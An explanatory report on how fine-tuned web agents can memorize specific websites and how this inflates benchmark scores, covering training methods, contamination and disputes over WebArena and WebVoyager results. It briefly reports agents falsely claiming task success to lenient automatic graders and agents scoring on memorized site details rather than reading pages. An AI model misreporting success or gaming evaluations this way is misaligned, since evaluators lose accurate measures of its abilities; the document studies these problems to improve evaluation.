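# Site-specific memorization in fine-tuned web agents and what it hides from evaluators

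## What does a web agent see, and what can it remember about a website?

A web agent is an AI system that completes tasks for a user by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating. It is built around a large language model, often one that also accepts images, connected to an ordinary browser. Developers can make the model better at web tasks by training it further on a small set of websites. If they then test the agent on the same websites, a high score alone does not show whether it has become good at reading pages or has learned where things are on those sites.

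Site-specific memorization is an agent's reliance on learned facts about a particular website's routes, elements or positions when it should base its action on the current page. "Memory" is a loose term here, meaning only that training has made certain outputs more probable on certain sites.

### A shopping task, one step at a time

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) introduces BreakingWeb, a benchmark of seven imitation websites, and includes an example from its imitation of Amazon. The model is told to browse the Electronics category, find the cheapest item and add it to the cart. At step 3, it receives that instruction, its own last action, any error message, the page's address (which ends in `sort=price-asc`) and a text outline of the page. The outline lists a USB-C charging cable at $7.99 and a Bluetooth speaker at $24.99, each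 with an "Add to cart" button, labeled a25 for the cable and a35 for the speaker.

The correct reply is one line, `click('a25')`. The browser carries out the click, the shop updates its cart, and the model receives the new page. This repeats until the agent declares that it has finished, uses up its 40 actions, or runs out of time. A checker then compares the shop's data with what the task required.

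*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as a policy, π(aₜ | i, oₜ, h), which gives the probability of action a at step t, given the instruction i, the current observation o and the history h of earlier observations and actions. An agent that reads the page changes its action when the relevant part of oₜ changes, while one that relies on memory takes much the same action whatever oₜ contains, as long as the instruction and the site match its training.

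Agents have other kinds of memory that are easy to confuse with facts stored in a model's weights. Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *WorkArena*, a benchmark on the workplace software platform ServiceNow, point out that each observation covers only the current view of the page, so an agent needs some record of what it saw earlier in the same task. Some systems also keep a file about each site. *WebChallenger* (2026), for example, describes an agent that crawls a website's pages and clickable elements in advance and stores the result for later tasks. An evaluator can read such a file but has no similar list of the facts that fine-tuning has put into a model's weights, so those facts are the harder problem.

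### The same button in four formats

What an agent can memorise depends on what its developers show it. Suppose an online shop has a search button near the top right of a 1280 by 720 pixel browser window. The details below are invented, but the formats are standard.

| Format | What the model receives | How it presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| HTML, the page's code | `<button bid="12" id="srch-7f2" type="submit">Search</button>` | `click('12')`, or code with a selector such as `#srch-7f2` |
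| Accessibility tree, a simplified text outline of the page's elements | `[12] button "Search" clickable` | `click('12')` |
| Numbered marks | a screenshot with a box labelled 12 around the button | `click('12')` |
| Plain screenshot | the picture alone | `mouse_click(1152, 36)` |

A selector, also called a locator, is an expression that identifies an element by its attributes or its place in the page's code. The `bid` in the first row is a number that BrowserGym, an open-source toolkit for running web agents, adds to every element. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of an "Upvote" button on a forum, which an agent can press with Python code that looks for the form containing the text "17705", with `click("169")`, or with a mouse click at x=121, y=197.

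Models also use different coordinate systems. In BreakingWeb, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models give positions in raw pixels, while Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen use a grid from 0 to 1000 in each direction, which puts the invented button at (900, 50). The benchmark's window is 1024 by 768 pixels for Claude and 1600 by 900 for GPT models, so a remembered position is specific to a window size as well as a website.

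None of the formats is complete. Lù and colleagues note that a screenshot misses the entries of a closed drop-down menu, while the full code makes the useful parts hard to find among material needed only to display the page. Drouin and colleagues measured ServiceNow pages at 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) even after basic cleaning. That length is one reason developers often choose the accessibility tree.

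### How developers train an agent

Training is optional for web agents, and *A Survey of WebAgents* (2025) lists a family of them that run on prompts alone. When developers do train an agent for web tasks, they start from a base model, which here means the model before that training. Fine-tuning is further training of the base model on a narrower body of data, in this case web tasks.

Behaviour cloning fine-tunes a model on recordings of completed tasks. A person or a stronger model completes a task while software logs the page and the response at every step, and training makes each recorded response more probable given what came before it. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) defines the loss as −log π(y | h), averaged over the recordings, where y is the recorded response and h is the page and history that led to it. In a recording of the shopping task, training treats `click('a25')` as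 the correct output for step 3 and counts an equally good alternative as an error, because the demonstrator did not take it.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The agent attempts the task itself and receives a reward, often just 1 for success or 0 for failure at the end, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. Developers tend to combine it with behaviour cloning. Ishmam and Marino observe that the reinforcement-learning methods with the best results for open models all include a behaviour-cloning phase.

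### Frozen sites and live ones

Research on web agents often uses four benchmarks. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on self-hosted imitations of four kinds of website (a shop, a forum, a software-development platform and a store's management pages), plus a map and a copy of Wikipedia. WebVoyager tests agents on 15 popular live websites. Mind2Web contains recordings of people doing more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, stored as cached pages. Online-Mind2Web, from *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The usual score is the success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes according to the benchmark's checker. *Back to Basics*, from October 2026, still uses WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and WebArena-Lite, a reduced WebArena.

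What an agent remembers about a website stays accurate much longer if the site is reset for each test than if it is live. Scripts reset WebArena's sites to a fixed starting state, so a fact about its shop will still be true at the next test. Live sites change over time, and when Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, 47% had become invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

### Five things worth remembering

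The simplest thing an agent can memorize about a website is the answer to a task. If the task is to name the cheapest item in Electronics, a model whose training data included "USB-C cable, $7.99" can reply without opening the shop, so the observation format makes no difference. In principle, agents can do this on WebArena, because its tasks are identical on every run and its checker grades information-seeking tasks by comparing the agent's reply with a stored answer. WorkArena makes this harder by generating 19,912 variants of its 33 tasks.

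An agent might also remember page addresses. If it has learned that `sort=price-asc` puts the cheapest goods first, it can skip the sorting menu, as long as it can open an address directly. WebArena allows this through a `goto(URL)` action. BreakingWeb's action lists contain no such command, and its screenshot agents do not receive the current address. *WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed to find these shortcuts. To find the cheapest blue kayak on a classifieds site, the system replaces more than eight clicks and keystrokes with a single search call that sets the query, category and sort order.

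An agent can also remember an element's identifier, either a temporary number like a25 or a selector from the page's code, but only if the format it sees includes identifiers. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of how to choose among formats, notes that its screenshot agents output no element numbers. The study also counts cases where text agents named a number that was not on the page. Those numbers could come from training, but the agents could also have carried them over from an earlier step or made them up.

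An agent that clicks by coordinates can instead remember screen positions. Knowing that the search button was at (1152, 36) doesn't help an agent that works only from the accessibility tree. An agent with numbered marks can see where the button is but must still identify it by number. Prabhu and colleagues consider pixel coordinates more brittle than element targets when a layout changes. The reason, according to *MT-Web2Code* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, is that coordinates shift whenever the browser rearranges the page around an edit.

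The last thing an agent can memorize is the sequence of steps for a task, such as opening the category, sorting by price, taking the first item and adding it to the cart. It can do this with any page format, but the sequence's usefulness depends on how abstractly the agent remembers it. "Sort, then take the first" works in most shops, while a list of element numbers or positions fails as soon as one of them changes. When Ishmam and Marino collected training data, they could not reuse a recorded run on a redesigned copy of the same site, but they could reuse a written plan for the task.

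### Do element numbers stay the same?

Whether an agent can usefully memorise an element identifier such as a25 depends on the software between the browser and the model. In WebArena, according to Zhou and colleagues, that software generates the numbers as it walks through the page's tree of elements. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe BrowserGym's identifier as unique and generated for each element, which leaves open whether a button keeps its identifier after a reload. The toolkit's manual, ServiceNow Research's *Observation space* (2024), only refers readers to the WorkArena paper, where Drouin and colleagues also say only that the identifier is unique.

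The sample script in BrowserGym's *Action space* is a better clue. It starts a WorkArena task with a fixed random seed, then issues `click('a46')`, `click('a2157')` and `fill('a2164', 'Asset tag')` without looking at the page. This can only work if these element numbers are the same in every new session, so the script in effect relies entirely on memorised details of the site.

Other researchers have found it harder to reuse recorded elements. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, replayed recorded actions on WorkArena in fresh browser sessions and found that the page's tree differed between sessions because of timestamps and elements that depend on loading time. They had to clean up both trees and renumber the elements before the recorded targets matched. *GEPA-Curator* (2026), which improves an agent's written instructions over many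 rounds, reports that a run on WebArena's GitLab site produced a new rule that the agent must never reuse an earlier element id, because ids change on every step.

The numbers probably repeat on a frozen site when the software counts through the tree and the page loads identically. This is an inference from how the counting works, and the documentation does not guarantee it. One extra banner near the top could shift every later number. BreakingWeb's harness rejects a number that is missing from the current page, which catches some stale memories, but it would not catch a remembered a25 that now belongs to a different button.

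Selectors can last longer, depending on which properties of an element they use. *ProgramDistill* (2026), which records actions in web apps for later replay, avoids the ids and class names that development tools generate, since these can change each time a developer rebuilds the app. It stores descriptions based on an element's role, label or visible text. If a model has memorised "the button labelled Search", that description will still work after most rebuilds, and it also works on many other websites.

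### Memory or general knowledge?

Much of what a web agent knows in advance is useful. For example, an agent may have learned that online shops tend to put the basket icon at the top right, which will usually save it time on a shop it has never visited. This isn't site-specific memorization, because the knowledge is about shops in general and the agent can drop it when the page shows the basket elsewhere.

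Moving the basket and checking whether the agent fails is not enough to show memorization, because an agent that relied only on web conventions could also fail, even if it had never trained on the site. TimeWarp, for example, gives three imitation websites six designs each while keeping the tasks and data fixed, and some of the oldest designs have the search box at the bottom of the page. The base model has also learned the conventions, so it has to be tested on the same designs. If the fine-tuned agent scores above its base model on the design it trained on but below it on another design, convention can't explain the lower score.

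Ishmam and Marino trained one small open model, Qwen-3 4B Thinking, on only the oldest design, and its success rate on that design fell from 29.1% to 14.6%. Its poor results on the other designs are therefore not evidence of memory, because the training had made it worse on every design.

An agent trained on a site with the search box at the bottom might have learned a bad general habit, "search boxes are at the bottom", without remembering anything particular about the site. Testing the agent on an unfamiliar website with the same layout would distinguish the two, because the habit would help there but facts about the old site would not. The most direct sign of memorization is an action that fits the old version of a page and makes no sense on the new one, such as requesting an address that no longer exists or clicking the blank spot where a button used to be.

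The comparison needs the model from before and after training, so Ishmam and Marino used only open models, and those they trained have 4 to 8 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot repeat it on a commercial agent unless the company releases both versions. Enomoto and colleagues, who were studying how much a page can be shortened, provide some indirect evidence for larger models. They took successful WorkArena runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1, hid the elements that the model had named as relevant, and let it continue. For 81 of the 321 sampled steps, the task then failed twice in a row, as their criterion required. In 80% of the 59 cases they kept, the critical set was a single element.

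At those steps, the agent's action clearly depended on the page. The remaining steps are hard to interpret, since the agent may have found the same information elsewhere on the page, recovered by another route, or already known where to go. The experiment was not designed to distinguish these explanations, and all three models are older than the strongest agents of late 2026.

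## Why does training on a few websites favour memory over reading the page?

On a small set of unchanging pages, an agent that remembers where a button is and an agent that reads the button's label make the same clicks. Behaviour cloning compares only the clicks, so it does not favour the agent that reads the label.

### Two rules with the same loss

The behaviour-cloning loss, −log π(y | h), depends only on the probability the model assigns to the recorded response y, given the page and history h, and not on why that probability is high or low. A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the model assigns the recorded click a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if it assigns 0.99.

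Suppose a site has a row of five buttons, and the one labelled "Search" is third on every page in the recordings. The rules "click the third button" and "click the button labelled Search" both give the recorded click a probability of 1, so both have a loss of zero. More recordings of the same pages won't distinguish them, and neither will a test on the same site, because both rules are right every time there. If someone shuffles the five buttons at random, the label rule still always works, but the position rule works one time in five.

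A few exceptions in the recordings would make the label rule fit them better than the position rule. If Search is elsewhere on one page in ten, a position rule does best by giving the third button a probability of 0.9 and splitting the rest among the other four. Its average loss is then 0.46 per click, while the label rule's is still zero.

When the two rules tie, the loss alone doesn't determine which one the model learns. That depends on what the base model already knew and on details of the training process, so this part of the argument shows only that memorization is possible.

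### What models do when the instructions never change

The closest measurement comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to copy expert moves in the game. The prompt named the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" in all 3,981 training examples. The researchers then changed the names in the prompt, for example to the numbers 1 to 4.

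They also built a "fake" version, in which the prompt asks for numbers but the checker accepts only the old words. A model can score there only by ignoring the prompt. These are the success rates for Qwen:

| Training | Usual commands | Numbers | Random symbols | Fake version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Moves only, varied command names | 91% | 89% | 84% | 0% |
| Moves with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 22% | 3% |
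| Moves with reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 55% | 0% |

The model trained on bare moves kept using the old command names whatever the prompt asked for. Early in training, both models mostly used the new commands when told to, but they gradually stopped. Lin and colleagues conclude that cloning taught the models to use the parts of the input that varied, such as the positions of the boxes, and to ignore the parts that stayed the same. Replacing the command names with random words in each training example fixed the problem.

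The effect was weaker in one case, an arithmetic card game. Qwen still solved about a quarter of the problems after the researchers changed the values of the face cards, and it scored only 1% in the fake version.

A menu or row of buttons that looks the same in every recording would be the website equivalent of the puzzles' fixed command names. This is an analogy, since Lin and colleagues did not test web agents.

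### How one remembered click can sink a task

An agent with 95% accuracy per step completes an eight-step task about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), assuming the steps are independent and all of them must succeed. At 80% per step, it completes the task about 17% of the time.

If the eighth step of such a task is the shuffled button, the agent still gets each of the other seven steps right 95% of the time, but it clicks the button by position and succeeds one time in five. Its success rate on the whole task falls from 66% to 14%. One memorized click that every run must make is therefore enough to cause a large drop after a redesign, so such a drop doesn't show that the agent had memorized most of the site.

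Treating each step's success as independent is a simplification, and real agents can do better or worse than it predicts. An agent that notices a wrong page can go back, which raises its chances of success. But recordings of successful runs contain few wrong pages, so an agent trained to copy them has had little practice with what follows its first mistake. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives this as a reason to let agents learn from their own attempts, which include mistakes and recoveries.

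### What strengthens the shortcut, and what weakens it

Some developers train on one site on purpose. *AutoSurfer* (2026) describes a separate Qwen2.5 model for each of four WebArena sites, all tested on the same benchmark. This is sensible for someone who needs an agent for one site, but it is also the setting where a score is the weakest evidence that the agent reads the page. The opposite approach is to train on many sites, as in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), which used 97 sites and left out any that overlapped with the tests.

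Frozen copies add to the problem because every recording shows the same layout. Ishmam and Marino give a theoretical account of this for versions of a single site. Suppose an agent trains on k versions, with M examples from each. With high probability, its expected loss on a new version exceeds its training loss by at most

B√(C / 2kM) + B√(C / 2k)

B is the largest possible loss on one example, and C grows with the number of models that training could produce and with the confidence required. More examples from the same version shrink only the first term. Increasing the number of versions from one to four halves both terms.

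They checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, but the result shows only the direction of the effect and gives no usable number, because B and C are enormous for a real language model. A high upper bound on the error also doesn't prove that the error is high. In their own experiments, variety was not enough when they trained Qwen-3 4B on actions alone. Six versions did no better than one (18.5% against 19.5%).

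Task templates might have a similar effect. Many benchmarks generate tasks by filling in a blank, as in "find the cheapest item in [category]". Only the category varies, so, by Lin and colleagues' reasoning, an agent trained by behavioural cloning could treat the rest of the procedure as fixed.

The evidence on templates is indirect and comes from phone apps. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) evaluates 13 agents on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in Android apps. Several of the agents had been tuned on the benchmark's templates. On the original apps, the agents averaged 46.0% with the old templates and 45.2% with newly written ones. On other apps of the same kind, the averages were 32.7% and 31.4%. Changing the app lowered the average by about 13 points, compared with about 1 point for changing the templates. The averages could still hide an effect in the few agents that had trained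 on the templates.

Training on actions without reasoning may be another cause. When a training example contains only a click, the model has nothing else to copy, whereas a written thought such as "the search box is in the footer" connects the click to something on the page. In the Sokoban results, adding reasoning raised the score on numbered commands from 0% to 80%, even though the command names in training never varied, but the score on random symbols reached only 22%.

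Ishmam and Marino found that adding thoughts, notes and plans to the recordings raised the score of a Qwen-3 4B web agent from 23.3% to 38.5%. They tested it on a design that was in the training data, so the gain doesn't show that the agent forgets less or relies less on memory. Unlike many recorded clicks, though, plans stay valid after a redesign.

Long reasoning can make an agent's clicks less accurate. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this often happened in agents that work from screenshots, and attributed it to the training loss. Its recordings average 210 tokens of reasoning per step, so the few tokens that specify where to click contribute little to the loss. Mixing in examples without reasoning and giving the action tokens more weight improved the results.

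In *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents*, Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same 12,000 examples with and without reasoning. Reasoning made almost no difference, and the best versions found about 81% to 82% of the elements in a standard test. Neither study tested whether reasoning reduces memorization.

### Does reinforcement learning memorize less?

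On a frozen site, reinforcement learning has the same blind spot as cloning, since clicking the third button earns the reward every time.

There are still reasons to expect reinforcement learning to differ from cloning. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of attempts and scores each one as (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where rᵢ is its reward. If every attempt succeeds, every reward equals the mean and the model stops changing. GRPO therefore won't remove a position rule that always works, but it stops reinforcing it, whereas cloning keeps pushing the probability of the recorded click towards 1. With GRPO, the agent also sees pages that no demonstrator visited and gets credit for any route that works.

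Those advantages depend on the agent actually using the website. Yang and colleagues describe a less resource-intensive kind of reinforcement learning, in which the agent proposes an action for a recorded page and is rewarded for matching the demonstrator. As in cloning, only the recorded action counts, so a position rule that fits the recordings would score perfectly.

#### The 2025 claim

The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers, and behaviour cloning is one form of it. Chu, Zhai and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) by training an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a street-navigation task. Both methods started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of computation.

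In a text version of the navigation task, the model was trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Its accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning. A version with street images is a closer parallel to an unfamiliar website. The model was trained on routes in New York and tested in other cities, where reinforcement learning raised its score from 16.7% to 77.8% and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

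The shared checkpoint had already been through some supervised fine-tuning. Every run failed when Chu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on the card game without that step. Reinforcement learning also could not restore performance under new rules if the starting checkpoint had too much supervised fine-tuning. If web agents behave the same way, details memorized during cloning could survive later reinforcement learning, which is a concern because developers usually do the cloning first.

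#### Contrary results

The collapse to 1.3% looks much like the failure of the Sokoban models that kept outputting "up" and "down". Lin and colleagues reproduced that kind of failure and removed it by changing only the training data. Qwen trained by imitation on data with varied command names and reasoning scored 97% to 100% on renamed commands, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement learning.

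This result only partly supports imitation, because the reasoning examples came from another model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also a weak baseline, since it solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026), which tested Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models on reasoning problems. Supervised fine-tuning generalized as well as reinforcement learning when both had the same budget of sampled attempts, and better when the examples also came from a careful mix of sources. Neither this study nor the Sokoban one used websites, but together they suggest that much of the difference between the two methods comes from the data each usually gets.

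#### Tests on agents that use screens

Claims about screen agents are often stronger than the measurements behind them. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) state in *MobileGUI-RL* that training on recorded runs causes "overfitting to specific UI templates", but they present this as a motive for their method rather than a measured result.

The most direct comparison comes from *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (October 2026), which describes 8-billion-parameter agents that practised on live iPhone apps. On Android, which was new to them, they did nearly seven times as well as a baseline trained by imitation, though that baseline may have scored very low. Agents also see more varied pages in live apps than in a fixed set of recordings, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The part of the system that locates elements on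 the screen was trained by imitation and stayed frozen throughout.

Reinforcement learning can also teach shortcuts. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments, including WebShop, a simulated online shop. Training on WebShop raised the larger model's score there from 28.6 to 86.5, but raised its scores in the other four environments by an average of only 4.8 points.

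Training the same model on BabyAI, a grid game, cut its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. Like the third button, the list was a constant of the training environment. But a grid game differs from a shopping site much more than shopping sites differ from each other, and the experiment had no imitation-trained agent for comparison.

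Supervised training and reinforcement learning are often hard to separate in practice. *OpAgent* (2026), which includes a 72-billion-parameter model tuned with reinforcement learning, describes feeding successful attempts back into the supervised training data. A clean comparison for web agents would train one base model both ways on the same websites, with the same number of attempts, and then test both versions on changed pages. None of these studies made that comparison, and none trained any of the strongest agents of late 2026.

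## How far can knowing the test websites raise a benchmark score?

Knowing the test websites can, in principle, raise a benchmark score to 100%. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*AI Agents That Matter*, 2024) point out that a lookup table could get full marks on many agent benchmarks, which typically have only a few hundred fixed tasks. No real agent is a lookup table, so the practical question is how much of an agent's score comes from material it saw before the test.

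### Tasks, answers and websites

Researchers call a model contaminated if its training included parts of the test. A web agent can be contaminated in three ways. If the test task is to find the cheapest item in a shop's Electronics section, the agent may have been trained on that exact task, on its answer, or only on other uses of the shop's website, through its developers' recordings of people doing hundreds of other things there, such as reading reviews or cancelling orders.

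The usual check for contamination looks for the wording of the test questions. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to the web pages an agent opens during a test. The researchers find the longest string of characters that a page shares with the question and divide its length by the length of the question, so a result near 1 means the page contains the question almost word for word.

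Checking for shared wording works for tasks, and with an extra step for answers, but it misses familiar websites. A recording of someone cancelling an order shares almost no wording with a question about the cheapest item on the same website, but it shows the model the menu, search box and address format that it will need in the test. To catch this, an evaluator has to compare the list of training websites with the list of test websites. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* describes doing so before training, but many papers on WebArena take the opposite approach.

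### Same sites, new tasks

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on 647 of WebArena's 812 tasks and tests them on the other 165, which make up WebArena-Lite. The split comes from earlier papers. It keeps the test tasks out of the training data, but the training data still includes every test website.

Most of the test tasks probably also closely resemble tasks in training. *SteP* (Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues, 2023) counts 170 task templates in WebArena, with three to five tasks each. If 165 test tasks were drawn at random, at least 95% of them would share a template with one of the remaining 647. A test task may therefore differ from a training task only in the product name.

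Even so, when Chen and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to imitate 20,000 recorded steps, the models scored only 5.5% to 7.3%. The best result, 14.5%, came from practice in a simulation, where a language model predicts the page that would follow each action. An agent that practised only on a simulated WebShop, a different shop, also did better on WebArena than the agents that imitated recordings from WebArena itself. For these small models, the training method mattered more than having seen the sites.

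Test data may also have leaked into the simulation. Chen and colleagues built it using successful runs by agents from the public WebArena leaderboard, which covers all 812 tasks. For WebShop, they say they used only runs on tasks outside the test set. For WebArena, they give the general 647-task split but don't say whether they filtered the leaderboard runs in the same way.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) is clearer about what its test measures. It trains a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on synthetic tasks from WebArena's sites, then tests it on 381 WebArena tasks written by a separate group of people. The paper calls this result "in-domain" and uses "out-of-distribution" only for benchmarks on other sites, such as WorkArena.

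#### OpAgent's two scores

*OpAgent* reports two WebArena scores that involve different kinds of exposure. The lower one, 38.1%, comes from a single model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which Ant Group trained with reinforcement learning on the test tasks themselves. The model practised on a local copy of the test websites without the stored answers, and another AI model judged its attempts. The paper calls this test-time training and notes that an earlier study used the same set-up.

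Before training, the model scored 27.4%. The scores before and after training count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. With a single attempt, the gain was 8.1 points. The score rose from 8.2% to 42.3% on the map site and by 3.5 to 9.3 points on the other four sites. The model may have learned something particular about that map or how to operate maps in general, since either would produce the same result.

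The higher score, 71.6%, put OpAgent at the top of the WebArena leaderboard in January 2026. This system uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro for planning and checking, and a fine-tuned Qwen model to find elements on the screen. Some of its site knowledge comes from tips that people wrote for each WebArena site. According to the paper, this follows the practice of two other high-scoring systems, IBM's CUGA (61.7%) and ColorBrowserAgent (71.2%). The results tables don't include OpAgent without these tips, so their effect on the score is unknown.

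### The SteP case

Hand-written site knowledge caused a dispute about WebArena in 2024. SteP, which Sodhi and colleagues had built on GPT-4 Turbo, led the leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, more than double that of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over 10 points ahead of the next entry.

SteP uses a library of 14 "policies". Each is a prompt with instructions and examples for one kind of subtask, such as searching through a list. A policy can call other policies or itself. For example, to find all of a user's commits (saved code changes), the list-searching policy goes through the code repositories and calls itself inside each one. To write the policies, the developers grouped WebArena's own task templates by function. The 14 policies covered at least 50 of the 170 templates.

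Kapoor and colleagues objected that this amounted to hard-coding solutions to the benchmark's tasks. Several tasks on WebArena's imitation of Reddit require visiting a user's profile, and SteP's policy was to add "/user/" and the username to the site's address. If the site changed its address format, the policy would stop working, and the risk of such failures compounds over a long task. They expected SteP's score to be drastically lower on unseen websites, but did not test this.

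They also acknowledged that Sodhi and colleagues, who developed SteP, had a different aim: to combine policies for a fixed set of tasks that they knew in advance. For that purpose, the critics wrote, "STeP's design choices make sense." The first limitation in the SteP paper is that someone has to write the policies by hand for every new domain. The critics worried that a company might use the leaderboard to choose an agent for its own website, and they put the responsibility on benchmark designers. Of the 17 agent benchmarks they reviewed, seven had no held-out test set and no stated plan to add one.

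A comparison in the SteP paper partly shows how much of the agent's score came from knowing the tasks. The earlier agent scored 15% and SteP scored 33%. Putting the policies' instructions and examples into one long prompt, up to a limit of 8,000 tokens, gave a score of 23%. So about 8 points of the gain came with the written material, and about 10 more came from dividing it into separate policies. The 8 points may also include the effect of a newer model, since the earlier agent used an older version of GPT-4.

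Results by site suggest that covering more task templates helped. SteP gained most on the Reddit imitation, where its score rose from 11% to 59%, and Sodhi and colleagues attribute this to their policies covering more of the templates there. But the approach was also useful outside WebArena. On MiniWoB++, a set of simple web exercises, SteP solved 96% of 45 kinds of task with example recordings from only six.

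Other problems pushed the leaderboard score both up and down. Kapoor and colleagues found that SteP's evaluation left out eight tasks and marked some failed tasks as correct. But the Reddit imitation limits how often a user can post, so running its posting tasks one after another caused failures that were not the agent's fault.

### Why did scores fall from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web?

By early 2025, several developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues then tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web and had people grade every run. Three of these agents also had published WebVoyager scores, which Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, collected:

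| Agent | WebVoyager, developer's figure | Online-Mind2Web, human grading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 87% | 61.3% | 26 points |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | 45 points |
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% | 59 points |

Online-Mind2Web's harder tasks and stricter grading explain much of the fall in scores, so these gaps overstate the effect of leaving familiar websites.

#### Harder tasks

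Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent that types one query into Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there, without doing anything else on the website. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web. On the easy Online-Mind2Web tasks, which take a person at most five steps, it solved nearly half, about the same as on WebVoyager, but it solved only 3% of the hard ones.

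The easy tasks therefore allow a rough comparison at equal difficulty. Operator completed 83.1% of them, close to the 87% OpenAI reported on WebVoyager, despite the different websites and stricter grading. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4%. There were only 83 easy tasks, so Operator's figure could be off by about 8 points either way. Still, most of Operator's 26-point fall disappears on the easy tasks.

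#### Stricter grading

WebVoyager's automatic grader relies on the agent's final message as well as its screenshots, and it often accepts a false claim of success. When Xue and colleagues applied this grader, with GPT-4o as the judge, to Browser Use's runs on Online-Mind2Web, it agreed with human graders 71.3% of the time. Even if every disagreement was a failure wrongly marked as a success, the grader could have raised the score from 30% to at most 59%, still far short of 89%.

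Browser Use's developers also left out 55 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks as impossible, although Akkil and colleagues considered many of them merely difficult. Counting all 55 as failures would lower the 89% to about 81%. The developers rechecked by hand the runs their grader marked as failed or uncertain, but not those it marked as successful, so corrections could only raise the score.

Akkil and colleagues tested Operator on the same websites with changed tasks and rules. Their revision of WebVoyager keeps its 15 website categories but replaces trivial tasks, updates old dates and requires the agent to use the named site. Human graders gave Operator 68.6%, about 18 points below OpenAI's figure. Most of the researchers work at Emergence AI, which makes the rival Agent-E, but they published their tasks and grading tool.

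Operator scores 68.6% on the revised WebVoyager and 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web, a gap of about 7 points. Unfamiliar websites might account for some of this gap, but the two tests also have different tasks, graders and dates.

#### Familiar websites

Browser Use had the largest fall, but site-specific memorization is an unlikely explanation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a language model, so it has no weights of its own to store facts about WebVoyager's sites. Its developers could have adjusted the prompts to suit those sites, and the underlying model's training data may have included text about them, but neither would involve fine-tuning a web agent on the 15 websites.

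Online-Mind2Web may also be familiar to some agents. Of its 300 tasks, 225 come directly or indirectly from Mind2Web, a dataset that many developers use for training. OpAgent's supervised training, for example, includes Mind2Web recordings. WebVoyager's tasks also started from modified Mind2Web tasks. An agent trained on Mind2Web could therefore have an advantage on both benchmarks, and the difference between its two scores would not show the size of that advantage.

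Performance also varies greatly among well-known websites. On the revised WebVoyager, Operator completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com. The choice of websites can therefore change an average score considerably, even if the agent has memorized none of them.

### Where the two benchmarks stand in late 2026

A version of Google's Project Mariner that explores several possible routes before choosing one scored 90.5% on WebVoyager, the highest score in the table that Akkil and colleagues published in March 2026. Google removed an unspecified number of outdated tasks before the test. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish the best agents on WebVoyager.

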